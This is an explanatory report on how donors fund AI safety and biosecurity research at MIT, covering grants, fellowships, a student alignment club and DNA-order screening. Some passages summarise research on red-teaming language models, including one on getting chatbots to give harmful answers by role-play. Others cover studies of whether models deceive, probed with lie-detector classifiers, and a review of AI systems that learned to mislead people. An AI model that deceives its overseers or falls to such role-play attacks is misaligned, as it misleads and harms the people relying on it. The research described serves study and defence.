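Madry resigned from OpenAI in May 2026 and planned to study the economic effects of AI, according to AIChief's *Aleksander Madry Exits OpenAI*. La Nación's *Prioridad central* (2026) reported that he returned in October to work with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the preparedness team he had founded, but the company says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026). Hadi Salman, who led the work on protecting photos, also joined OpenAI after his doctorate.

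The grant probably does not deserve credit for any of this. Madry was one of the best-known researchers on robustness well before 2021, and OpenAI would very likely have wanted him anyway. Still, the moves show how quickly people can leave a university lab that a donor has paid to strengthen. A company can offer them more computing power and access to models that no university has.

### The 2017 hope in 2026

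Robust training works only against the changes in *S*. For photos, a researcher can define *S* as every change too small to see. But an attacker can type anything into a chatbot, and nobody has found an *S* that covers all the ways to phrase a harmful request. Even for photos, defences that looked strong often failed once an attacker studied them. Tramèr and colleagues got past thirteen published defences by tailoring their attack to each one.

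AI companies now put several layers of protection around a model instead of relying on the network to resist every attack. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, concerns a model that can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said that such a model required stronger safeguards, and it covered robustness against abuse separately from monitoring. Open Philanthropy's belief that worst-case behaviour would matter for safety has held up well, but better training alone has not produced secure networks as hoped.

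The Algorithmic Alignment Group's *Research* page lists two papers on latent adversarial training, which uses the min-max idea in a different form. A developer disturbs the numbers inside a language model, rather than the text it receives, and trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. The developer doesn't have to list every harmful phrasing in advance, but still has to decide how large a disturbance to allow.

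### The Algorithmic Alignment Group and the April 2022 round

According to Hadfield-Menell's home page, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, his group studies how people can examine what happens inside an AI system, how a system can learn reliably from human feedback, and what arrangements, among AI systems and in society, would let people oversee these systems. The group's papers cover topics such as formal contracts between AI agents, recommendation systems, and copyright law.

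Open Philanthropy invited applications for alignment projects on deep learning and recommended a set of awards in April 2022. Its *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* originally listed a total of $14,459,002 and placed Hadfield-Menell under "truthful and honest AI". Good Ventures' record of the same round has a slightly different list of recipients and a total of $16,604,737, revised in May 2025. Neither gives individual shares, but each names 24 people, so an equal split would be between $600,000 and $700,000 each. The actual awards may have varied a lot. The funder filed the round as a single entry, so Hadfield-Menell's share is not among the seven awards under MIT's name in its database.

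### Do language models lie?

The group's paper *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) closely fits the "truthful and honest AI" heading and credits a grant from Open Philanthropy. It compares two ways of getting an answer from a language model. A researcher can query the model by asking a question and reading the probability it gives to each answer, or ignore the model's answer and use a probe, a simple classifier that takes the numbers in the model's last layer and predicts whether a given answer is correct.

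Other researchers had found that probes were slightly more accurate than queries. Some concluded that models "lie", meaning that a model has the right answer internally but gives a different one. If so, a probe could serve as a kind of lie detector, which would be very useful for overseeing an untrusted system.

Liu and colleagues tested two small models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ), and true and false statements written by volunteers or paid workers (CREAK). Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would get about half right. They also tried a weighted average of the two methods, choosing the weight using 500 separate examples.

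| Method, with GPT-J | BoolQ | SciQ | CREAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 61.8% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Probe | 62.5% | 88.6% | 71.0% |
| Weighted average | 62.7% | 90.5% | 71.3% |

They then sorted the cases where query and probe disagreed. In "confabulation", the model confidently gives a wrong answer while the probe is unsure. In "heterogeneity", each method does better on a different set of questions. They used "deception" only for cases where both are confident, the probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, and stressed that they were not claiming the model intended anything.

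Deception in this sense was rare on BoolQ and SciQ. CREAK had a substantial number of such cases, but also many in which the probe was wrong. On SciQ the weighted average beat the probe by nearly two points, so the model's stated answers contained correct information that the probe missed. That would be surprising if the model simply represented the truth internally and gave false answers. Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration, meaning that answers a probe rated 70 percent likely to be right were right about 70 percent of the time.

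The comparison also favoured the probes, because the researchers had trained them on labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct answers too, querying it outperformed the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but trailed it by 1.7 on BoolQ. Querying GPT-J on CREAK did no better than guessing, and the researchers thought a better prompt would probably change the results. Some of the apparent deception may therefore come from a badly phrased question.

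Both models were small even in 2023, so the study is weak evidence about whether today's models deceive people. Its more lasting contribution is the warning that when a model's output disagrees with a probe, a safety team has to rule out poor calibration and differences in what the output and the probe each do well before calling the model dishonest.

### Learning from people who disagree

Another of the group's studies, with different funders, concerns human feedback. Developers commonly ask people which of two answers they prefer and train a model to produce the preferred kind. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved that this training greatly exaggerates majority opinion. If a share *p* of people prefer an answer, the trained model gives it with a probability proportional to

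*π*₀ × *p*^(1/*β*)

where *π*₀ is its probability before this training and *β* is a setting that controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Developers typically set *β* between 0.01 and 0.1. Suppose the two answers start out equally likely and 80 percent of people prefer one of them. At *β* = 0.1, the odds of 4 to 1 become 4¹⁰ to 1, or about a million to one, and the minority's answer practically disappears.

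The setting *β* controls both how close the model stays to its starting point and how varied its answers are. Slocum and colleagues split it into two settings, so that a developer can increase variety separately. On hard school mathematics problems, their version did 10 percent better than standard training when each model had 128 attempts. On easy and medium problems, standard training did best, and too much variety lowered the quality of the answers.

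### How BERI spends money for a university group

Open Philanthropy has also supported the Algorithmic Alignment Group through BERI, the charity that hires and buys for university researchers. Andrew Critch founded BERI in 2017, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, and it does not charge research groups for its services. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* lists an award of $30,000 over three years from September 2024 for Hadfield-Menell's group. It followed an award in March 2024, but the September record does not include the amount of that award.

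A university group applies to BERI, which chooses the groups it will help. A donor can then give BERI money to support a particular group. The group's members ask BERI for what they need instead of going to the university's purchasing or personnel office. BERI pays for it directly, so the money never passes through the university's accounts. Good Ventures' record of another BERI award, for a research centre at Berkeley, lists $500,000 over two years for interns' stipends, software and computing.

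Speed is the main argument for this arrangement. BERI says it helps groups do things that are difficult or impossible through university administration. In January 2022 it surveyed 58 people at the groups it worked with, and 28 replied. On average, they estimated that 35 percent of the projects BERI had helped would not have happened otherwise, and that another 54 percent would have taken longer or required more work. One respondent described the usual processes as "incredibly painful or impossible". These figures probably overstate BERI's value, since it ran the survey itself, mostly asked people it had helped recently, and fewer than half replied. But only one of the 23 people who answered a question about delays said BERI had caused any.

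The arrangement saves the donor little in overhead, since under Open Philanthropy's usual cap MIT would have taken only about $2,700 of the $30,000. MIT gains more, because it avoids an overhead shortfall of about $14,200. But BERI's payments don't help fund the MIT buildings and administration that the group still uses.

The main objection is that BERI moves spending outside the university's oversight. When MIT hires a research assistant or signs a contract, its staff apply its rules on pay, competitive purchasing and conflicts of interest, and its auditors can examine the spending. These checks cause some of the delay that researchers complain about. BERI's staff make the decisions when BERI does the hiring or contracting, and a department head may not know how much help a group is getting, or from whom. Professors must still follow MIT's rules on research conduct, and BERI publishes information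 about its activities and donors, but neither gives MIT control over BERI's spending.

The objection matters little in practice for $10,000 a year, but it matters more for larger sums, such as the $451,571 that Open Philanthropy recommended giving BERI for work with Kevin Esvelt's group. BERI is also not independent of its donors. According to the EA Forum, it had received roughly $17 million by July 2022, about 70 percent of it from Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

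### Who else pays

Hadfield-Menell has several sources of support besides Open Philanthropy. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* lists him as a 2022 early-career fellow of AI2050, a programme of the philanthropy founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy. He has also held MIT's Bonnie and Marty Tenenbaum career development professorship, according to Tech Policy Press' *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*. Some of his students have their own funding. Stephen Casper had a fellowship from FLI, and the study of human feedback credits an NSF graduate fellowship as well as the Schmidt award.

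| Group | Known money from Open Philanthropy | Other funders |
|---|---|---|
| Madry's lab | $1.43 million over three years | NSF, DARPA, US Air Force, Google and Facebook fellowships |
| Algorithmic Alignment Group | Undisclosed share of the April 2022 round; BERI awards in March 2024 (amount not given) and September 2024 ($30,000) | Schmidt Sciences, NSF and FLI fellowships, an MIT career development professorship |
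| FutureTech | $20.3 million in four awards | NSF, Accenture, IBM, Lincoln Laboratory, an MIT partnership with the US Air Force |

A group with many funders can still depend financially on one of them. FutureTech names as many other funders as Madry's lab does, but one donor may have supplied as much as four fifths of FutureTech's money. Madry and Hadfield-Menell also hold faculty posts that do not end when a grant does.

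## Fellowships and the student alignment group

A doctoral student without a fellowship usually depends on an adviser's grants, and so has to work on whatever those grants cover. A fellowship pays for one student and gives them more say over their research. FLI and Open Philanthropy have each funded fellowships at MIT, but only for a handful of people between them. FLI's fellowships now come with an unusual condition on later jobs. Open Philanthropy has also supported MIT AI Alignment, a student group that reaches far more people than the fellowships do.

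### The terms of FLI's fellowships

The Future of Life Institute has offered the Vitalik Buterin fellowships, named after its largest donor, since 2021. They are part of a $25 million grants programme that the institute announced on its podcast.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, FLI pays a doctoral student's tuition and fees for five years and may extend the funding. At universities in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, the student also gets $40,000 a year to live on. A further $10,000 pays for research costs such as travel and computing. If FLI provides the research fund only once, a full award is worth $210,000 plus tuition.

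Postdoctoral researchers get $80,000 a year and the same research fund, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*. The forum user mmfli wrote in *AI Existential Safety Fellowships*, a call for applicants to the 2024 class, that the funding lasts three years if FLI approves a progress report each year.

Current fellows explained in *Welcome to Apply the 2024 Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI* that each of a student's advisers must confirm support for the student's work on AI existential safety, and that a student who changes adviser needs a new confirmation. Students already in a doctoral programme had to show that the money would let them switch to such research, or continue it when nobody else would fund it. After that, FLI asked only for a report of about one page each year.

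A fellow's research has to meet FLI's definition. Fellows can study how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and which research would make one less likely. They can also do technical work that could, if it succeeded, reduce the risk to a very low level. FLI's examples include examining the inside of a model to predict how it will behave in new situations, and designing AI systems whose goals give them no reason to deceive their overseers or gather resources.

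By default, FLI does not fund work on preventing smaller harms, such as crashes by self-driving cars or racial bias in software that predicts reoffending, which it calls valuable but outside the fellowship's scope. It also excludes research that makes AI systems more capable in general. A student can still get money for either kind of work if it is part of a coherent plan for reducing existential risk. An experiment on self-driving cars could therefore be accepted or rejected depending on how well the student explained its relevance to much more powerful systems.

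### Casper and Park

Few of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) fellows have been at MIT. FLI lists 17 technical doctoral fellows through the class of 2026. Only Stephen Casper (class of 2022) is at MIT, while six are at the University of California, Berkeley. Of the four postdoctoral fellows, only Peter S. Park (class of 2023) is listed at MIT. FLI also funds doctoral research on how the United States and China might jointly reduce the risks of AI, but none of the five people named in its *US-China AI Governance PhD Fellowships* is at MIT.

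Casper joined Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group. The Future of Life Institute's short profile *Stephen Casper* describes his aim as finding and fixing flaws in how neural networks handle concepts that people understand, with as little manual work as possible. It also calls him an effective altruist.

FLI credits Casper with three papers from 2023. One of them, *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, is about red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. Automated red teaming usually needs a classifier, a program that recognises bad answers. Casper and his co-authors pointed out that a developer with a good classifier could use it to block those answers, so the red teaming would add little. They wanted a method for testers who don't yet know what a bad answer looks like.

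In their method, testers first collect a wide range of the model's outputs. People then label a sample of them, and the testers train a classifier on those labels. Finally, the testers train a second model to write prompts that draw out answers the classifier marks as bad, rewarding it for variety so that it does not keep repeating one successful approach.

Casper and his co-authors tried this on GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, looking for prompts that made it state falsehoods. People labelled 20,000 statements as true by common knowledge, false by common knowledge, or neither. The third label covers the many sentences a language model produces that are opinions, or too vague or obscure for an ordinary person to judge. Because the labels relied on common knowledge, the classifier learned what people commonly believe, which is not always the truth. A prompt may therefore score well because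 of a weakness in the classifier rather than in GPT-3.

The other two papers are about chatbots. One describes how an attacker can get a chatbot to give harmful answers by having it play a character who would give them. The other surveys the weaknesses of training models on human feedback. FLI credits it to Casper and two other fellows from the class of 2022, Cynthia Chen in Zurich and Usman Anwar in Cambridge. FLI holds events where fellows meet, which should encourage collaborations like this one, though the three might well have worked together anyway.

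FLI's list leaves out much of Casper's work. He also co-wrote the study of whether language models lie, which credits an Open Philanthropy grant, and a later study on removing dangerous biology from a model's training data. The fellowship most clearly paid for his time rather than for any particular paper.

FLI reports no results for any of its postdoctoral fellows, but Park was the lead author of *AI deception*, a 2024 review in *Patterns* of cases in which AI systems had learned to mislead people or opponents in games. *AI deception* counts a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, whether or not it intends anything. FLI's definition singles out this sort of behaviour, although the connection between the review and the fellowship money is unclear.

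### Half of gross pay

Anyone who wins a Buterin fellowship must now agree to donate half of their gross pay each month, including half of any bonuses or stock options, if they join certain AI companies within two years of completing the fellowship. The fellow and FLI must agree on the charity. The rule covers companies that, in FLI's view, are racing to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities and are not pushing for strong, binding regulation. FLI names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI as examples. Jobs on these companies' safety teams count too.

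Gross pay is pay before tax, so the condition costs a fellow more than half of their take-home pay unless tax relief makes up the difference. Suppose a former fellow earns $3,850 a week, the rate Anthropic pays in its own four-month research programme, according to the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*. That is $200,200 a year, so the fellow has to donate $100,100, or about $8,340 a month. For simplicity, the table below uses a flat tax of 30 percent.

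| | Donation reduces taxable pay | No tax relief on the donation |
|---|---|---|
| Gross pay | $200,200 | $200,200 |
| Donation | $100,100 | $100,100 |
| Tax | $30,030 | $60,060 |
| Left to live on | $70,070 | $40,040 |

At the same tax rate, someone on FLI's postdoctoral stipend of $80,000 would keep $56,000. The company job therefore still pays better than the fellowship FLI offers as an alternative if there is full tax relief, but considerably worse if there is none. At the company salary, the former fellow would give away $210,000, the value of a doctoral stipend and research fund, in a little over two years.

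Stock could make the condition much harsher. Suppose the company also gives the fellow $200,200 a year in options that cannot yet be sold or transferred. Donating half their value, $100,100, in cash as well would use up the entire salary. A fellow could presumably wait and donate the options later, but the published wording has no rule for this or for valuing shares in a private company.

The wording also gives no end date for the donations. The two-year limit determines whether a new job triggers the condition, and the promise then appears to last as long as the job. A fellow who joins OpenAI 23 months after finishing could have to donate half of their pay for a decade, while one who joins two months later would owe nothing. FLI may intend a shorter obligation, but a fellow would be wise to ask before signing.

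### FLI's reasons and the case against them

The Future of Life Institute says it wants a community of safety researchers "free from financial conflicts of interest". The concern is reasonable, because a student who hopes to earn a large salary at an AI company in three years has a reason not to criticise that company today, and may avoid research whose results would embarrass it. Halving the expected pay weakens that reason while the student is still at university, which is when it matters most to FLI. The worked example shows that the reason does not disappear, and a fellow willing to wait two years can keep all of the pay.

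FLI's other reason is that it considers moving to one of these companies "a net negative for humanity", and it asks fellows to confirm that they know this is its view. This reason goes beyond conflicts of interest, and it explains why FLI exempts companies that push for strong regulation. A researcher who wants a job at an exempt company has just as much money at stake, so if FLI cared only about financial independence, it would apply the condition to every AI company.

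The condition seems to have attracted little public debate, but people concerned about AI risk have argued for years about whether to work at these companies. *Should you work at a frontier AI company*, a 2024 article from the career advisers 80,000 Hours, recommends such jobs in some cases because much of the important work on safety, security and governance happens inside the companies. If that is right, FLI pays to train safety researchers and then discourages them from working where they could apply their training. For example, a Buterin fellow who had joined Aleksander Madry's team on catastrophic risks at OpenAI would have owed half of their pay.

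FLI's supporters can answer that a respected safety team also helps its company by making products more reliable and easier to sell, and that it can reassure politicians while the company builds ever more powerful systems. Madry's case gives them some support too, because OpenAI moved him off that team after about a year. One career can't settle the matter, and the answer probably differs between companies and jobs, but the condition treats all five named companies and every role the same way.

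People close to the two funders have also made different choices. Joe Carlsmith, who led a team at Open Philanthropy that examined how dangerous advanced AI might be, left for Anthropic. He wrote about the decision in a personal capacity, so his views are not Open Philanthropy's policy. FLI would consider the same move by one of its fellows harmful.

Max Tegmark, FLI's president and an MIT professor, divides the whole field in a similar way. As *Plan 1 and Plan 2* quotes him, one camp thinks that superintelligence (AI far beyond human abilities) is inevitable and that its own company or country should therefore build it first, but safely. The other camp opposes the race itself. *Plan 1 and Plan 2* calls this division counterproductive. A commenter on Tegmark's *Which side of the AI safety community are you in* thought it was fine to point out an important disagreement, but objected to a title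 that encouraged people to think in terms of sides. Under the employment condition, a student has to make a financial commitment to one side at the start of a doctorate, perhaps before forming a firm opinion.

The fellowships also raise a concern about fellows' independence from FLI. A fellow relies on a campaigning organisation for up to five years of income and must confirm, before receiving the money, that they know its opinion. Fellows are free to disagree with that opinion, but one who concluded that safety work inside the companies does a lot of good would be contradicting the funder on a point it clearly cares about.

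Buterin set out his differences with FLI on 13 March 2026, according to Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin's SHIB Gift Backfires*. He said that his earlier donation did not mean he agreed with FLI's current political stance, and that large political campaigns on AI safety could lead to authoritarian outcomes or a backlash, according to CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI's Push on AI Safety*. He was not commenting on the employment condition, but that condition favours companies that lobby for strong regulation, so fellowships in his name now promote a political approach he has publicly questioned.

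### Whom the condition binds

FLI gives no start date for the condition. The call for the 2024 class does not mention it, and neither does the longer account by current fellows. These omissions are only weak evidence that the condition did not exist then, because summaries often leave out such details. ResearchConnect's *Applications Open for 2026 Vitalik Buterin PhD and Postdoctoral Fellowships* also omits it, although the condition now appears beside FLI's own terms for that round.

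The list of companies is better evidence. Google DeepMind took its present form in April 2023, when Google merged two research groups, and Elon Musk announced xAI that July. FLI therefore cannot have used the current wording when Casper's class accepted its fellowships in 2022. It had probably also chosen the class of 2023, including Park, before Musk announced xAI. FLI may have had an earlier version of the condition, but there is no sign of one. The current text also seems to apply only to people who accept a fellowship after reading it, since it covers what a person will do "if I accept" one. Casper and Park were therefore most likely free to work wherever they wanted.

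FLI took no applications in autumn 2026 and says it is pausing to reconsider the programme's direction. It has given no date for a decision and has not said whether the employment condition is part of the review. Nothing in the announcement suggests that current fellows will lose their funding. The immediate effect on MIT is small, but a three-year award to Park would have ended around 2026 and a five-year award to Casper would end around 2027, so MIT may soon have no Buterin fellows unless the programme resumes.

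### The Open Phil AI Fellowship

Open Philanthropy started its own doctoral fellowship in 2018 and spread the money for each class over five years. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* lists the class of 2022 as the latest. The five classes cost about $9 million and supported 41 people, four of them at MIT.

| Class | Fellows | Estimated cost | Applicants | Fellows at MIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
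| 2018 | 7 | $1,245,000 | Over 180 | Jon Gauthier |
| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 | Over 175 | Andrew Ilyas, Julius Adebayo |
| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 | Over 380 | None |
| 2021 | 5 | $1,300,000 | 397 | Tan Zhi-Xuan |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 | Not stated | None |

The figures for 2021 come from Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy gave a total of $1 million for four fellows that year, but named five.

If each MIT student received an average share of their class's money, the four together received about $1 million. Open Philanthropy listed the fellowship as the recipient, so none of this money appears under MIT's name. The total is much less than FutureTech's $20 million but not far below Madry's $1.43 million grant.

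Open Philanthropy defined the research much more loosely than FLI does. It chose students partly for their interest in the long-term effects of AI, then gave them what it called a "broad mandate" to decide which research would be most useful. Gauthier used computer models to study how people learn and understand language, according to Open Philanthropy. Under FLI's definition, he would probably have needed to explain how that work could reduce the risk of catastrophe. Tan worked on a subject closer to alignment, asking how a machine could work out a person's goals and values from behaviour while allowing for people's imperfect reasoning.

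The two students in the class of 2019 worked on reliability. Open Philanthropy described Ilyas as interested in robust learning systems and the principles behind modern machine learning. He was later lead author of the *Datamodels* study from Madry's lab. Open Philanthropy was funding a student in this field at MIT two years before its grant to Madry. Adebayo wanted methods that could guarantee properties such as privacy and fairness, which FLI would not automatically count as existential safety.

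Some of this support probably changed very little, because Open Philanthropy picked a few people from hundreds of applicants, and students that strong can usually find other money. The fellowship may have had more effect on what they studied and whom they met at its gatherings than on whether they finished a doctorate. Tan is now an assistant professor at the National University of Singapore and runs a lab on cooperation between people and AI. That is a good result for a funder hoping to build an academic field, though the lab doesn't add to MIT's own capacity.

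Open Philanthropy mentions no restriction on later jobs in its descriptions of the five classes. One member of the 2018 class, Chris Maddison, was already a research scientist at DeepMind while studying at Oxford. Gauthier had spent time at Google Brain and OpenAI before he came to MIT. The funder presented these backgrounds as part of the students' credentials and evidently did not think that links to an AI company disqualified them.

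In 2022, five of Open Philanthropy's eleven fellows also held Buterin fellowships, and the funders split the cost of each equally, according to Open Philanthropy. The five were Chen, Anwar, Erik Jenner, Johannes Treutlein and Zhijing Jin, all outside MIT. They were five of the eight doctoral fellows whom FLI lists for that year. Casper was not one of them, so FLI did not share his fellowship with Open Philanthropy. Sharing the cost freed money for other students, but the overlap also shows that the two funders were often choosing the same people. A student whom both rejected would have had fewer alternatives than the existence of two programmes suggests.

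Open Philanthropy continued to support individual students after the numbered classes ended. Andi Peng, an MIT student who works on how robots learn from people, reported receiving a fellowship from the funder in February 2023.

### MIT AI Alignment

In December 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $612,470 for MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). According to Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2023), the money was for operating costs and office space. Open Philanthropy recorded a separate grant of $143,751 to rent the group an office.

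Both went to the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a charity outside MIT. When hiring its first staff, CBAI said that four organisers of student AI safety work had founded it to increase the number of talented people working on AI risks. It supports MAIA and a sister group at Harvard, much as BERI supports university research groups.

Open Philanthropy filed the MAIA grants under building a community of people who work on catastrophic risks, rather than under AI research. That category accurately describes what the group does. MIT AI Alignment's *About MAIA* calls it a club for people "worried about human extinction due to AI" and dates it to 2022. The group names Coefficient Giving as its funder and Tegmark as its faculty adviser, which ties it to both of the main donors.

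Most people join through an eight-week reading group. MIT AI Alignment's *Get Involved* describes weekly meetings of about ten people, with two discussion leaders, free dinner, and no homework. Participants discuss how fast AI is developing, the evidence that models can pursue goals their makers did not intend, and possible responses through research or policy. Newcomers need no technical background. Students more interested in government can take a similar policy course run by the Harvard group.

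After the reading group, the programme becomes more practical. MAIA and CBAI run intensive courses outside term, where students learn to build and examine neural networks until they can reproduce published research. The courses require only some Python programming and introductory linear algebra. The MIT and Harvard groups hold a weekend retreat each semester. Full members can use the office at any hour, get computing power and research tools, and meet visiting researchers. Recent visitors have come from OpenAI; Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on controlling AI systems; and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose president, Nate Soares, wants the race to superintelligence to stop. Students therefore hear from both camps that Tegmark described.

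The group's size depends on who counts as a member. MIT AI Alignment claims over 300 active members and over 1,300 people in its online chat, while MIT's register of student clubs lists 127 members. All three numbers can be right, because students from other universities and independent researchers in the Boston area can join, and many people in a chat never attend anything. The register is probably the better guide to formal membership at MIT.

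MAIA's $612,470 grant would cover five years of living stipends, but not tuition, for about three Buterin doctoral fellows. Spread over 300 active members, it comes to roughly $2,000 each. But a fellowship pays for five years of a researcher's work, whereas much of MAIA's grant paid for a place to meet. The student group is the better use of money only if it leads some people to do valuable research who would otherwise have done something else.

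MAIA counts 43 papers by its members and alumni. It does not say how many of them began in the group, and some members would have written papers in their own labs anyway. Selection is also a problem, because applicants for membership must have finished the reading group or have equivalent experience, so full members were already interested when they joined. A better test would compare what accepted applicants and similar rejected ones did a few years later, but MAIA has published no such comparison.

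Former members have gone to OpenAI, Anthropic, Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Others work at the AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or in other policy jobs. MAIA doesn't say how many went to each, so it is unclear whether most alumni join companies or the organisations that scrutinise them. The technical courses prepare students for either, because making models more capable takes many of the same skills as safety work.

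MAIA presents jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic as a benefit of membership, while its faculty adviser leads an organisation that considers taking such jobs harmful. A new Buterin fellow who took one of those jobs within two years would have to give up half of their pay, but MAIA membership carries no such condition.

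## Kevin Esvelt's group and the organisations that grew from it

Kevin Esvelt leads the Sculpting Evolution group at the MIT Media Lab. Starting in 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended about $5.8 million for the group's research. It recommended another $9.4 million for SecureBio, a nonprofit Esvelt founded that has taken over much of the group's work on pandemics.

### From gene drives to pandemics

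Esvelt first became known for gene drives. An animal normally passes an edited gene to about half its offspring, so the edit stays rare unless it helps the animal survive or breed. A gene drive copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so nearly all offspring inherit it, and it can spread through a wild population even if it doesn't help the animals. Esvelt worked out how to build one with CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's profile *Dr Kevin M. Esvelt*, he and his colleagues described the idea publicly and urged safeguards before they tested it.

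The MIT Media Lab has explained how Esvelt's work on gene drives led him to work on pandemics. A gene drive lets one researcher change a whole species, but defenders have the advantage because the drive spreads only as fast as the animals breed and a second drive can undo the change. Defenders may not have that advantage against an engineered virus. Many thousands of people have the skills to make one, so safety depends on whether they know which virus to make and can get the DNA.

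Open Philanthropy's awards moved in the same direction:

| Date | Paid to | Amount | Term | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | MIT Media Lab | $1,000,000 | Two years | Catastrophic risks, global health and animal welfare |
| March 2021 | MIT Media Lab | $1,000,000 | Two years | Biosecurity |
| From November 2021 | BERI | $451,571 | Not stated | Support for the group (four grants) |
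| March 2022 | BERI | $100,000 | Not stated | Support for the group |
| December 2022 | MIT Media Lab | $2,648,881 | Three years | Biosecurity, mainly early detection |
| After December 2022 | MIT Media Lab | $264,000 | Gift | The group's research and related activities |
| Probably by early 2024 | MIT Media Lab | $890,000 | Three years | Secure screening of DNA orders |

Open Philanthropy listed the Media Lab as a separate recipient, so none of these awards is among the seven under MIT's name. The date of the screening award is uncertain, but the researchers had thanked Open Philanthropy for its support by March 2024.

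Some of the $5.8 million went to other institutions. Good Ventures records that the $890,000 also supported work at Aarhus University in Denmark, Northeastern University in Boston and the Weizmann Institute in Israel. Aarhus University's *Grant to increase security in DNA synthesis* puts the Danish researchers' part of the project at $474,000. If that came out of the $890,000, the other three institutions, including MIT, shared the remaining $416,000. If it was a separate award, Open Philanthropy spent nearly $1.4 million on the method. BERI, which hires and buys for university groups, received a further $551,571.

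Open Philanthropy described its 2019 award as funding for three subjects, including animal welfare. Two years later it was funding only biosecurity. This change in stated purpose could suggest that the donor was steering the research.

But Esvelt had turned towards biosecurity before the first award. The oldest item on the MIT Media Lab's list of news about the group is his argument that cryptography could help companies screen synthetic DNA. It predates an item about the 2018 controversy over scientists who recreated an extinct pox virus, so he was very probably making the argument before March 2019. SecureDNA's *Securing Global Biotechnology* says the screening team came together in 2019. Esvelt already had the idea, though Open Philanthropy's money may have helped to assemble the team.

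Work on early detection also began before the award that named it. According to SecureBio, two researchers on the project published an article about sampling air for new pathogens in February 2022. Esvelt's *Delay, Detect, Defend*, a plan for dealing with engineered pandemics, came out that November, a month before the award. The general biosecurity money from 2021 may have paid for some of this work, so the dates don't entirely rule out the funder's influence.

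Covid-19 also arrived between the first award and the second, and would have pushed a biologist with Esvelt's worries towards pandemics whoever funded him. The most likely explanation is that Open Philanthropy greatly enlarged an interest he already had. It is less clear what the group would have worked on without the funding. Global health and animal welfare disappeared from the grants' stated purposes after 2019, and Open Philanthropy doesn't explain whether it or Esvelt dropped them.

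### Screening DNA orders without reading them

Laboratories can order DNA online from companies that make it to a specified sequence. Many of these companies first compare each order with the genomes of dangerous organisms, but harmless sequences often resemble dangerous ones, so experts have to check the matches by hand. This is expensive, and some companies do not screen at all. Customers may also want to keep their orders secret from outsiders, and a public list of every dangerous sequence would help an attacker decide what to make.

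*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free system that screens DNA orders while keeping both the orders and the list of dangerous sequences secret. The DNA synthesis company's software cuts an order into short overlapping pieces and scrambles each one with a calculation that nobody can practically reverse. The database holds dangerous pieces scrambled in the same way. Two scrambled pieces match only if the originals were identical, so the database can check an order without a readable copy of either the order or the list.

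A simple version of this would be easy to break, because there are few enough possible short pieces that an attacker could scramble them all and look up any scrambled piece in the resulting list. SecureDNA therefore makes the scrambling depend on a secret key, which it keeps on separate servers that limit how many pieces anyone can scramble. The company filling the order disguises each piece before sending it to those servers, which keeps the order hidden from them.

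In a toy example of how the disguise can work, the number 3 stands for a piece of DNA, and every calculation keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. Raising the piece to the power of the secret key, here 4, scrambles it. The company therefore needs 3⁴ = 81, which leaves a remainder of 12.

1. The company picks a random number, 5, and sends the server 3⁵ = 243, which leaves 13.
2. The server raises 13 to the fourth power and sends back the remainder, 18.
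3. The company raises 18 to the ninth power and gets 12, the number it needed.

In the last step, raising to the ninth power undoes raising to the fifth, because the powers of 3 repeat in a cycle of 11 here and 5 × 9 = 45 is one more than a multiple of 11. The company never learns the key or sends the server the 3. Real systems use numbers far too large to guess.

A server that held the whole key would be a target, so SecureDNA divides the key among several servers. With five servers and a threshold of three, any three can do the calculation together, while an intruder who breaks into two learns nothing about the key. The servers also replace their shares of the key regularly, so the intruder would have to control three of them at the same time. Scientists who discover a new threat can add it to the database in scrambled form without revealing it to the people who run the database.

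To prevent false alarms, the researchers remove any piece that also occurs in harmless organisms. They tested the system on over 150,000 genes and shorter strands that customers had ordered from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China, about 67 million base pairs (the units of DNA) in all. SecureDNA refused 0.41 percent of the genes, all of which came from a listed hazard or a close relative of one. Six million of the base pairs stored data and had no biological purpose, and none of them set off an alarm. The prototype cost about $8,000 a year to run. Baum and colleagues estimated that $50,000 of hardware could handle the world's orders for the next five years.

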